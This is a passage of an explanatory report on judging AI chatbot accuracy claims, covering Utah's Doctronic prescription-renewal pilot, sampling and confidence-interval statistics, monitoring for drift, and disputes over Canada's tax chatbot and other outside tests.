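Doctronic's proposal to Utah, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), says the study shows the "tremendous potential and accuracy of our model". The proposal gives the 99.2 and 36.1 percent figures but omits the 9.3 percent of disagreements in which the clinician's note was better. The warning about agreement and accuracy appears only in the study, which Doctronic supplied as an appendix.

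Utah officials and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service launched in January 2026. Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the study convinced Doctronic's founders that the system could safely renew prescriptions, and it also "impressed" Utah's Department of Commerce.

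However, renewing a prescription is a different task from diagnosing and treating a new complaint in urgent care. Someone renewing a blood pressure drug has to check whether the drug and dose still suit a patient whose kidney function or other medicines may have changed. High blood pressure was the main diagnosis in only about 9 of the study's 500 visits, and an underactive thyroid in 5. Even a perfect result in urgent care would therefore be weak evidence about renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, said Utah should have asked for data on refills before the launch.

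The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later drew a similar distinction in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which discusses whether Doctronic needs access to patients' health records. The office wrote that prescription renewals for chronic diseases are not interchangeable with emergency or urgent care. A clinician in urgent care can observe the patient, whereas a decision about a long-term drug often depends on laboratory results and other changes since the last visit.

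The agreement covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. The AI checks the patient's identity, the existing prescription and a national pharmacy database, and then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
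| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

One of the benchmarks is the "physician concordance rate", or how often physicians agree with the AI. The agreement sets no minimum for it.

### The first five months

Utah released results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician. Physicians considered the handoff appropriate in 69 percent of those cases and overly cautious in 31 percent.

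These percentages can be put in a two-by-two table, scaled to 1,000 requests:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more first |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI passes the case on | 87 | 193 |

The AI and the physician agreed on 848 of 1,000 requests, or 85 percent. It is useful to split this agreement in two, as the FDA advises. The AI recommended renewal for 88 percent of the requests that physicians would renew (655 of 742), but withheld that recommendation for only 75 percent of the requests where physicians wanted more information first (193 of 258). By the first physician's judgement, the AI would have renewed a quarter of the prescriptions that needed another look. This is more relevant to safety than the 91 percent, although wanting a laboratory result doesn't mean the renewal would have harmed anyone.

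The state also reported a higher figure of 97 percent, the share of the AI's recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. This is discrepant review again, because the second physician didn't see the 91 percent that the first had approved.

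In an example with 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approves 91 and questions 9, and the second approves 6 of those 9. If the second physician had reviewed all 100 and also questioned 9, including the same 3, the second would have objected to 6 renewals that the first approved. Agreement would be 97 percent if either physician's approval is enough, 91 percent if only the first physician's counts, and 85 percent if both must approve. The state reasonably attributes the objections partly to normal differences between reviewers, but those differences would also lead a second reviewer to question some of the 91 approved renewals.

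The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is more useful than a bare percentage because it gives a baseline, which the 2025 study lacked. It still can't reveal mistakes that the AI and the reviewers share. The physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, a physician could approve a blood thinner without knowing of the danger.

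Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases behind these results. There were few cases, from no more than 250 patients if the phases followed the agreement. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check 10 percent of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires them to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. If the plan has changed, phase two will provide much less evidence.

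### The objections and the state's reply

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its members argued that each refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years.

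The state declined the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It invited the board to look at the pilot's data on how often the AI and physicians agreed.

The reply answers the board's concern about immediate harm better than its concern about later phases, when the AI could renew prescriptions before a physician sees them. The board's letter contains no data on errors and compares the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get. According to the policy memorandum, covering clinicians in ordinary practices often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber's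 approval. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare Doctronic's renewals with ordinary ones, using the same checks on both.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in a June letter to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It wanted evaluators to find out whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, and it opposed renewals without physician review until independent evidence showed that they were safe. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to trust a computer's recommendation too much. If Doctronic's reviewers have that tendency, seeing the AI's recommendation will raise their rate of agreement with it in phase one.

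The state has made changes since the objections began. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. About three months after the launch, an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreements between the AI and physicians that carried more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". The risk ratings came from Doctronic and cover only disagreements, so they leave out any dangerous renewal that both the AI and the physician approved.

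The state has also begun an outside evaluation, which it describes in slides as "third-party validation of reported data". If the evaluators only check Doctronic's records, they can confirm that the company counted the agreements correctly. To find mistakes that the AI and the doctors both made, they would need physicians who haven't seen the AI's recommendations to re-interview patients from a random sample of approved renewals and check their medical records.

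## How precise is the figure, and how long does it hold?

If a deployer tested its chatbot twice on the same day, using two random samples of real questions, it would get two slightly different accuracy figures. A confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be. For a random sample of n answers, of which a share p is correct, the usual 95 percent interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

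If 95 percent of 800 sampled answers are correct, roughly what Canada's AI Answers reported for its first trial, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 800), or 1.5 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from 93.5 to 96.5 percent. If the deployer drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the chatbot's true accuracy. Halving the margin requires four times as many answers.

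The interval for a single topic is much wider. If 40 of the 800 questions are about pensions and the chatbot gets 38 right, its accuracy on pensions is also 95 percent, but the usual formula gives a margin of 6.8 points and an impossible upper limit of 101.8 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 83 to 99 percent. If the chatbot got all 40 right, the usual formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would run from 91 to 100 percent.

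A confidence interval covers only sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of questions. It doesn't cover errors from an unrepresentative question mix, uncounted refusals or a lenient grader. Suppose a grader's mistakes turn a true accuracy of 86 percent into a reported 90. With 1,000 answers, the interval runs from about 88 to 92 percent and misses the true value. With 10,000 answers, it runs from 89.4 to 90.6 percent, which looks more convincing but still excludes 86.

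### Several questions from the same person

The formula also assumes that each answer is independent of the others. Answers to the same person are often right or wrong together, because the person has one complicated problem or words every question vaguely. In the Government Digital Service's app pilot of GOV.UK Chat, users asked roughly four questions each.

Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect. Suppose each user contributes m answers, each with variance v, and ρ is the correlation between any two answers to the same user. The variance of the user's total is then mv + m(m − 1)ρv, whereas it would be mv if the answers were independent. Dividing the first by the second gives:

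design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 800 answers come from 200 users with four questions each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9. The sample is as informative as about 420 independent answers (800 ÷ 1.9). The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 1.9, which raises it from 1.5 to 2.1 points. If each user's answers were always all right or all wrong, ρ would be 1, and the 800 answers would be only as informative as 200 independent ones.

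Clustering matters most in small pilots and when graders read whole conversations. It matters less in a random draw of 800 answers from a service with 100,000 users, which would include few people more than once. The effect can be large when a tester asks a model the same questions repeatedly. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple after accounting for clustering. Tripling the standard error corresponds to a design effect of 9, which would give 800 answers the precision of about 89 independent ones.

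### What no serious errors in the sample means

A deployer may check several hundred answers and find no serious error, such as advice that would make someone lose their home. The usual formula then gives an error rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, but serious errors may be too rare to have appeared in the sample.

If the true rate of serious errors is r, the chance that n random answers contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

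(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so:

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if n checks find no serious errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the serious error rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 300 clean checks, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and after 800, it could be 1 in 267. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the deployer needs about 30,000 clean checks. At three minutes each, that is 1,500 hours, or about 43 weeks of full-time work. If the checker finds one serious error, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the deployer needs about 47,000 checks instead.

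The rule assumes that the checker notices every serious error. If the checker notices only 60 percent of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (0.6n), or 5 ÷ n, and the number of checks needed rises from 30,000 to 50,000.

Deployers can check fewer answers if they know which questions could lead to serious errors. Suppose only 5 percent could, such as those about eviction or drug doses. An overall rate of one serious error in 10,000 answers then corresponds to 1 in 500 among the risky questions, and checking 1,500 of those without finding a serious error is enough. But this works only if the other 95 percent are harmless, which a small random check can't establish.

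### The same question, a different answer

A chatbot can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Language models usually generate words partly at random, and a small difference early in an answer can change its conclusion. The search step may also return different pages. According to *evalci*, the scores from two runs of the same model on the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

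An average accuracy figure doesn't show whether a chatbot always fails the same questions or occasionally fails any of them. These two invented chatbots have the same average accuracy:

| | Right on a single try | Right on all four tries | Right at least once in four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A: always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chatbot B: right 90% of the time on every question | 90% | 66% | Over 99.9% |

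Developers can find chatbot A's mistakes by testing each question once, but a user who asks again to be sure will get the same wrong answer. A user who asks chatbot B twice may notice a contradiction, but a tester who sees it answer a question correctly can't assume the next person will get the same answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, measured this difference for 18 models, using 544 prompts that are easy for people, in 136 families of four closely related tasks. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. The same five passed 85.8 percent of families on average (range 80.5 to 92.4 percent) when passing required a right answer on every repeat of all four tasks.

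The failures were probably concentrated in certain families. If each task is repeated four times, a model needs 16 right answers to pass a family. A model that is right 97 percent of the time and makes its mistakes independently would pass only 61 percent of families.

These results don't apply directly to a tax or benefits chatbot. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the test is harder for models than a random set of easy questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the prompts include an image, and that errors in reading images accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. An advice chatbot that handles only text would avoid those errors. It could still have a large gap between its average accuracy and the share of questions it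 always gets right, which a deployer can measure by asking it 200 questions four times each, with some changes in wording.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots' answers changed over time, using questions closer to those that advice chatbots receive. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on topics from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They counted a chatbot as consistent if it gave "materially the same answer" over time and when asked in different ways.

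Many answers were reliable, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases". In one, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also presented outdated policies and figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

The study is better suited to detecting change than to estimating accuracy. Asking 22 questions on each of 70 days produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, but if the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the design effect is 35.5 and the sample gives only as much information as about 43 independent answers. With each question asked once a day, a tester also can't separate random variation from changes to the model or to the web pages it retrieves. Asking each question several times within an hour, and repeating this each week, could separate them.

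Publishing a test can also change the answers. In an earlier trial, Full Fact found that some chatbots' answers changed after it published fact checks on the same claims. Most improved, but Grok corrected one error and added another.

### Why a figure expires

An accuracy figure describes one version of a chatbot answering one group of users under the rules in force at the time. Each of these can change within weeks.

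The deployer may replace the model. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built GOV.UK Chat so that it could switch to new models as they become available, and its lead product manager, Sam Dub, wrote that the team keeps the choice of model "under regular review". A new model is likely to be better on average, but it can fail on questions that the old one got right. The Open Data Institute called for continuing evaluation of chatbots because companies often update their models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned for the same reason that its findings on how people use chatbots to research political topics might not hold for later models.

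Changes to other parts of the system could also alter both the answer rate and the accuracy, even if the model stayed the same. For example, GDS was considering showing users the start of an answer before the chatbot had finished writing it. This would require redesigning some of the safety filters, because a filter that reads the complete draft can't withhold a sentence the user has already read.

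Guidance also changes. When Which? tested chatbots, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT directed someone looking for a lost pension to a service that no longer exists. A chatbot that searches official pages is less likely to make such mistakes if the pages and its copy of them are up to date. Suppose 15 percent of questions ask for a benefit amount, all the amounts rise in April, and the chatbot gives last year's amounts for a week. If it was previously 90 percent accurate on every kind of question, its accuracy that week falls to 0.85 × 90, or 76.5 percent.

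The people who use a chatbot after launch may differ from those who tested it. GDS ran its app pilot through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps, so the participants all used Apple devices and had agreed to try something new. The launched version is open to everyone with the app, and GDS planned to start testing the chatbot on the GOV.UK website later in 2026. Website visitors may ask different questions from app users.

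The launched software may also differ from the tested version, because developers usually keep fixing faults until release. The deployer can deal with this by testing the exact version it will launch, or by grading a sample of answers from the first weeks of public use.

### A simple monitoring plan

A deployer can check whether its figure still holds by grading a random sample of live answers every month. The sample has to be large enough to detect a meaningful drop in accuracy, and the deployer should decide in advance what result will trigger an alert.

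Suppose accuracy at launch is 90 percent. With 400 answers a month, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400), or 1.5 points. The deployer could raise an alarm whenever the monthly result is more than two standard errors below the launch figure, which here means below 87 percent. With 100 answers a month, the standard error is 3 points and the same rule sets the limit at 84 percent. The table gives the chance of an alarm in any one month:

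| True accuracy that month | 100 answers, alarm below 84% | 400 answers, alarm below 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 2% | 2% |
| 88% | 9% | 24% |
| 85% | 33% | 85% |
| 80% | 81% | Over 99% |

Each plan would produce a false alarm about once every four years. But in two months out of three, the smaller sample would miss a fall to 85 percent, while the larger one would usually detect it in the first month. Reviewing 400 answers at five minutes each takes about 33 hours of an expert's time. To detect slower declines, the deployer can pool each quarter's 1,200 answers and raise an alarm below about 88.3 percent, which would detect a fall to 88 percent about six times in ten.

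The launch figure needs to be reasonably precise for this to work. If the chatbot's true accuracy at launch was 88 percent and the deployer measured 90 by chance, the alarm will go off in about a quarter of months even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

Serious errors need a separate rule, because finding none in 400 checks is still compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 133. The deployer should therefore investigate even a single serious error, whatever the month's accuracy. A full year without one, over 4,800 checks, would lower the upper limit to 1 in 1,600, but only if the chatbot and its users had stayed much the same.

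An alarm doesn't show whether the chatbot got worse or the mix of questions got harder, so the deployer should record the model version, topic and date of each answer to tell the two apart. If 400 answers a month are spread over ten topics, each topic has about 40, and judging any one topic takes several months of results.

When the deployer plans to change the model, it should compare the versions before the switch instead of waiting for an alarm. Giving both versions the same new questions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, of 500 questions, the new version gets 30 right that the old one gets wrong, and the old version gets 15 right that the new one gets wrong. The new version is 3 points more accurate, with a margin of 2.6 points. If each version had answered a different set of 500 questions, the margin would have been about 3.5 points, and the same improvement could have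 been due to chance. After the switch, the deployer should use the new version's answers to set a new baseline for the monthly results.

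## What if an outside test finds a much lower figure?

In autumn 2025 Canada's national auditor reported that the tax agency's chatbot had answered two of six questions correctly, while the agency reported about 90 percent accuracy for a newer version. Both sides can be reporting honestly, because they may have tested different versions, questions or topics, and a very small test can be far off by chance.

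### Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency launched Charlie, a chatbot that answers general questions about filing taxes, in February 2020. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) describes documents that the agency tabled in Parliament in December 2025. By then Charlie had cost over $18 million and received over 18 million questions. The agency said that Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" had been 70 percent for a time. *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (iPhone in Canada, 2025) describes this as a threshold that Charlie met in internal testing. If 70 percent was a pass mark, the actual score may have been higher. Neither article gives the date of the test or the number of questions in it.

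The Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested Charlie as a small part of its audit of the agency's call centres. The auditors asked it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and found two of the answers accurate. Other public AI tools answered five of the six accurately. The audit report doesn't include the questions or the names of the tools, and it is unclear whether each tool got five right or whether five is a combined result.

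According to Nardi, the agency upgraded Charlie in November 2025 to a generative AI chatbot that had scored "approximately 90%" in pre-release testing. The agency added that it would have to review every transcript to determine exactly how many questions the new chatbot had answered correctly.

It is hard to tell which version of the chatbot each figure describes. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for an October hearing, states that a trial version of the generative chatbot answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August. So a generative version was in use months before the November upgrade, which was due to expand the chatbot's content from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000. The audit doesn't date its six questions, so the auditors may have tested the old Charlie or the early generative version. The 90 percent figure may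 come from before or after the expansion.

### What two out of six can show

If the six questions were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for Charlie's accuracy would run from about 10 to 70 percent. A chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time would get two or fewer right in about 7 percent of such tests:

0.3⁶ + 6 × 0.7 × 0.3⁵ + 15 × 0.7² × 0.3⁴ = 0.07

The audit result therefore casts some doubt on the agency's 70 percent figure but doesn't refute it. A chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time would do this badly only about once in 800 tests, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 33 and 90 percent. A change of version or a harder set of questions is a more likely explanation.

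Some of the questions may also have fallen outside Charlie's scope. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*, Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax, so it "had a hard time" with business questions. If Charlie failed both business questions, it got two of the other four right. A chatbot with 70 percent accuracy would get two or fewer out of four right about 35 percent of the time, so that result would not be surprising.

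Leaving out the business questions is fair if Charlie told the auditors that it couldn't help with them. If it answered them wrongly, they should count, because a shop owner could have acted on the answers. The audit doesn't separate wrong answers from replies saying that Charlie couldn't help.

The comparison with other AI tools is also weak. Suppose the other tools correctly answered three questions that Charlie got wrong, and Charlie correctly answered none that they got wrong. Even if the systems were equally good, all three differences would favour the same system a quarter of the time. The other tools may well have been better, but six questions are too few to show that, or to support the headline of Nardi's article, which calls the chatbot "wrong most of the time" a month after the upgrade.

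### Why the agency doesn't need to read every transcript

The Canada Revenue Agency is right that counting every correct answer would require checking every transcript. Its *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026. At five minutes each, checking the answers would take about 55,000 hours.

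Estimating accuracy takes far less work. The agency could check 1,000 of those answers, drawn at random, in 83 hours. If 90 percent were correct, the margin of error would be about 1.9 points. The margin depends on the number of answers checked and hardly at all on the number left unchecked, so a sample of 1,000 would be about as precise if the chatbot had answered 10 million questions.

The agency already uses samples to judge its telephone staff. According to the audit, the agency reviewed more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25, spending over 130,000 hours on the work. Even if a chatbot answer took as long to review as a call, checking 1,000 answers would add less than 1 percent to that work. Another Canadian team has done such checks on a smaller scale, with experts grading 30 percent of the questions in the AI Answers trials (Government of Canada, 2025).

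A sample would also show whether the 90 percent holds for questions as people really ask them. In *CRA's online chat services*, the Canada Revenue Agency asks users to write complete sentences, stick to one topic and avoid slang. If staff followed that advice when they wrote the test questions, the chatbot probably does worse on the public's questions.

The United States has a similar gap in its evidence. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax found the IRS's data on its chatbots' performance unreliable. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect returns.

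### How accurate are the human agents?

A chatbot's accuracy is more meaningful when compared with that of the service people would otherwise use. The auditors made 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency's telephone agents with general questions. The agents accurately answered only 17 percent of the questions about individual taxes and just over half of those about benefits and business taxes. Yet the agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) reports that its agents give accurate information 92 percent of the time.

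Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne defended the agency in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026) by saying that the 17 percent came from "50 calls out of 32 million". But the share of calls sampled hardly affects the precision of the estimate, and the agency's own 100,000 reviewed calls are also a tiny fraction of 32 million. If the 50 calls were a random sample, the confidence interval would be about 9 to 30 percent, still far below 92 percent.

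The type of question is a better defence. About 80 percent of calls concern the caller's own account, such as a locked login or the status of a claim, and the auditors asked only general questions. They also reviewed recordings of real calls, 51 of them about individual taxes:

| Type of call about individual taxes | Accurate |
|---|---|
| About the caller's account | 93% |
| General, from real callers | 50% |
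| General, from the auditors | 17% |

Weighting the results for real callers by the shares of the two types gives:

0.80 × 93 + 0.20 × 50 = 84 percent

If agents did as badly on every general question as on the auditors' questions, the result would be 78 percent. The mix of questions therefore explains most of the gap between 17 and 92 percent. The rest could come from lenient grading by the agency or from differences between individual taxes and the other areas the 92 percent covers.

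The 50 percent figure is uncertain because it probably represents only four accurate calls out of eight. The published percentages fit a split of 43 account calls and 8 general ones. The 17 percent figure has a different weakness. The auditors said they asked "a maximum of 5 questions", and if they put the same few to agent after agent, the result measures how well agents handle those questions more than how well they handle general tax questions.

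Champagne also said that the auditor and the agency get the same figures when they use the same method. This is nearly right for accuracy on individual taxes. The agency had rated 87 percent of a sample of calls accurate and complete, and the auditors rated 84 percent of the same calls accurate but only 74 percent complete. The recordings also showed 71 percent accuracy for account calls about business taxes, so the high figure for account calls doesn't apply to every caller.

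Charlie's two out of six doesn't show whether it is better or worse than the agents, because their 17 percent lies within Charlie's interval. To find out whether the new chatbot is better than a phone call, the agency could ask the chatbot and the phone agents the same general questions and have the same people grade the answers without knowing their source.

### The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's test of GOV.UK Chat

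LITRG tested GOV.UK Chat with common tax questions, such as who must file a tax return, and published three examples. One answer, about a house given to a sister, was wrong. Another, about a £33,000 pension, was right only if the user had no other significant income.

LITRG called the third answer comprehensive. The question was whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest needs to do a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that savings income requires one only above £10,000, added that the person might have to file for other reasons, and described how the tax authority collects the tax when no return is needed.

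LITRG said its tests suggested lower accuracy than the Government Digital Service's 90 percent, but warned that its samples were much smaller and covered only tax. It published neither the number of questions nor a score. Its three examples illustrate different kinds of result, so a reader shouldn't treat them as a score of one out of three.

The examples are also compatible with the 90 percent figure. A chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 questions. The deployer's chatbot could be weaker on tax than on other topics and still reach 90 percent overall.

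LITRG's test is still valuable for what it found. The mistake about the gift could cost someone thousands of pounds whatever the chatbot's average accuracy, and the Government Digital Service can look for the same fault in answers to similar questions without knowing how common it is.

### Saturn's 57 percent and the voting test

Figures from critics need the same checks as figures from deployers. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports a test by Saturn, a financial technology firm. Saturn asked 18 AI models 121 financial questions, five times each. On average, 57 percent of the answers were wrong. On "harder" questions the average was 88 percent, and some models were wrong 99 percent of the time.

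The test produced 10,890 answers to only 121 different questions. Repeating a question adds little independent information, so the margin of error for a single model could be as large as 9 points. An average over 18 models also doesn't describe any product people use, since the best model may be far more accurate than the worst.

The share of harder questions has a large effect on the 57 percent. If half of the 121 were harder, the models were wrong on about 26 percent of the others. For users who ask a harder question one time in ten, the error rate would then be:

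0.10 × 88 + 0.90 × 26 = 32 percent

That would still be a high error rate for financial advice, but a much lower one than the headline suggests.

Which? has tested chatbots with both everyday questions and questions that contain false premises. *Can AI replace financial advice?* used questions based on search trends, and Which?'s money experts rated every response. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes an earlier test that asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The allowance for these tax-free accounts is £20,000, but ChatGPT didn't notice the mistake. People do make such mistakes, so the question is fair, but a test full of false premises would measure how well a chatbot corrects its users and could badly understate its accuracy on ordinary questions.

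A critic may not have tested the product that people use. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test used Claude's developer interface, which programmers use to connect the model to their own software, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive.

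That is a reasonable objection, since a chatbot's instructions and search tools can change its answers. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Either side could settle this by asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both scores.

### How a test can make a chatbot look worse

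A good chatbot can score much lower on an outside test that uses harder questions and stricter grading, even if neither side has made a mistake. For example, a hypothetical chatbot answers 95 percent of ordinary questions and 45 percent of hard ones correctly. If 10 percent of the questions in the deployer's test are hard, the chatbot scores 90 percent. If half the questions in a critic's test are hard, it scores 70 percent. If the critic also fails a fifth of the answers that the deployer would pass, because they leave out a detail, the score falls to 56 percent.

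A charity for people in debt has good reason to test hard cases, because its clients have them. A tester looking for faults should also use difficult questions. But it is misleading to present the result as the error rate for everyday use.

Commercial interest can affect these choices without anyone falsifying data. A firm that sells financial software or human advice may gain customers if general chatbots look unreliable, while a deployer gains if its chatbot looks good. Each can choose questions and a grading rule that suit it, and decide whether to publish. Saturn's interest is a reason to look closely at its questions and marks, but doesn't show that they were unfair.

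Newspapers and advocacy groups also tend to notice bad results more than good ones. Suppose ten groups each use 20 random questions to test the same chatbot, whose true accuracy is 90 percent. The chance that at least one group measures 75 percent or less is about 36 percent. If only that group publishes, readers will see a low figure from an honest test and won't hear about the other nine.

### Manufacturers and independent studies of COVID-19 tests

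Medicine has many examples of this conflict. *Clinical Accuracy of Instrument-Read SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Rapid Diagnostic Tests (Ag-IRRDTs)* cites reports that new rapid tests for COVID-19 performed markedly worse than their manufacturers specified. A systematic review, *COVID‐19 rapid antigen tests approved for self‐testing in Australia*, found that published estimates of home tests' sensitivity were between 8.2 and 88 percentage points lower than the manufacturers' figures.

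| How people took the sample | Lowest sensitivity | Highest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Without supervision | 20.9% (MP Biomedicals) | 74.3% (Roche) |
| With supervision | 7.7% (V-Chek) | 84.4% (Panbio) |

An 88-point gap requires an independent figure of 12 percent or lower, so the largest gap is probably V-Chek's. If so, its manufacturer must have reported about 96 percent.

The manufacturers' studies often lacked the details needed to check them. Six didn't report how participants were chosen, and seven gave no information about the reference standard. In two others, about half the participants were infected, which suggests that the researchers had recruited known cases separately from healthy people, a common cause of spectrum bias. Panbio's manufacturer had compared its home test with another version of the rapid test that wasn't intended for home use, and two similar tests can agree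 because they miss the same infections.

Two studies can also report different figures because they tested different patients, even if neither study is at fault. Rapid tests detect infections more easily when a person carries a lot of virus. If a test finds 95 percent of infections with a lot of virus and 40 percent of those with little, its sensitivity is about 90 percent when nine in ten patients have a lot, but about 68 percent when only half do. Parvu, Gary and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked for the test maker Becton, Dickinson and Company, reviewed results for people with and without symptoms in *Factors that Influence the Reported Sensitivity of Rapid Antigen Testing for SARS-CoV-2*. The reference standard also affects the measured sensitivity, because laboratory PCR tests can detect traces of virus after a person has stopped being infectious. A rapid test that misses those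 traces is counted as wrong, even if the question is whether the person can infect others.

The independent figures are therefore not automatically the true ones. They are more useful to someone testing at home if the study's participants, sampling and purpose were similar to those of home testing. A common evaluation makes products easier to compare, as in the German study *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests* (Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues, 2021). Few such evaluations exist for tax or benefits chatbots.

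### How to compare two conflicting figures

Someone with two different figures for the same chatbot can check the possible causes of the gap, starting with the easiest.

1. Check that both figures describe the same product. Compare the version, the date, the interface and the web pages it could search. If these differ, as they may for Charlie, the figures don't necessarily conflict.
2. Put both figures in the same form. A 57 percent error rate is 43 percent accuracy, but only if both sides treat refusals, partial answers and repeated questions in the same way.
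3. Work out whether chance could explain the gap. For two independent samples, the margin of error for the difference is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared margins. If one figure is 90 ± 3 and the other 80 ± 8, the difference is 10 ± 8.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.
4. Compare the questions. If both sides publish results by topic or difficulty, recalculate both figures for the question mix that users have. This step accounts for most of the gap between 17 and 92 percent for Canada's telephone agents.
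5. Exchange answers. Each side's grader marks a random sample of the other side's answers, without seeing the original marks.

The exchange separates the effect of the questions from that of the grading. For the invented chatbot that scored 90 percent with its deployer and 56 percent with its critic, it would give:

| | Deployer's grader | Critic's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's questions | 90% | 72% |
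| Critic's questions | 70% | 56% |

Switching to the critic's questions lowers the score by 20 points with the deployer's grader and by 16 with the critic's. Switching to the critic's grader lowers it by 18 points on the deployer's questions and by 14 on the critic's. The questions and the grading therefore contribute about equally to the 34-point gap.

The two sides can then deal with each cause separately. To resolve the difference in questions, they can draw a random sample from the live service. To resolve the difference in grading, they can ask specialists who work for neither side to mark the answers the graders disagreed on and a random selection of those they agreed on.

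## What must a deployer disclose, and how can it produce a sound figure?

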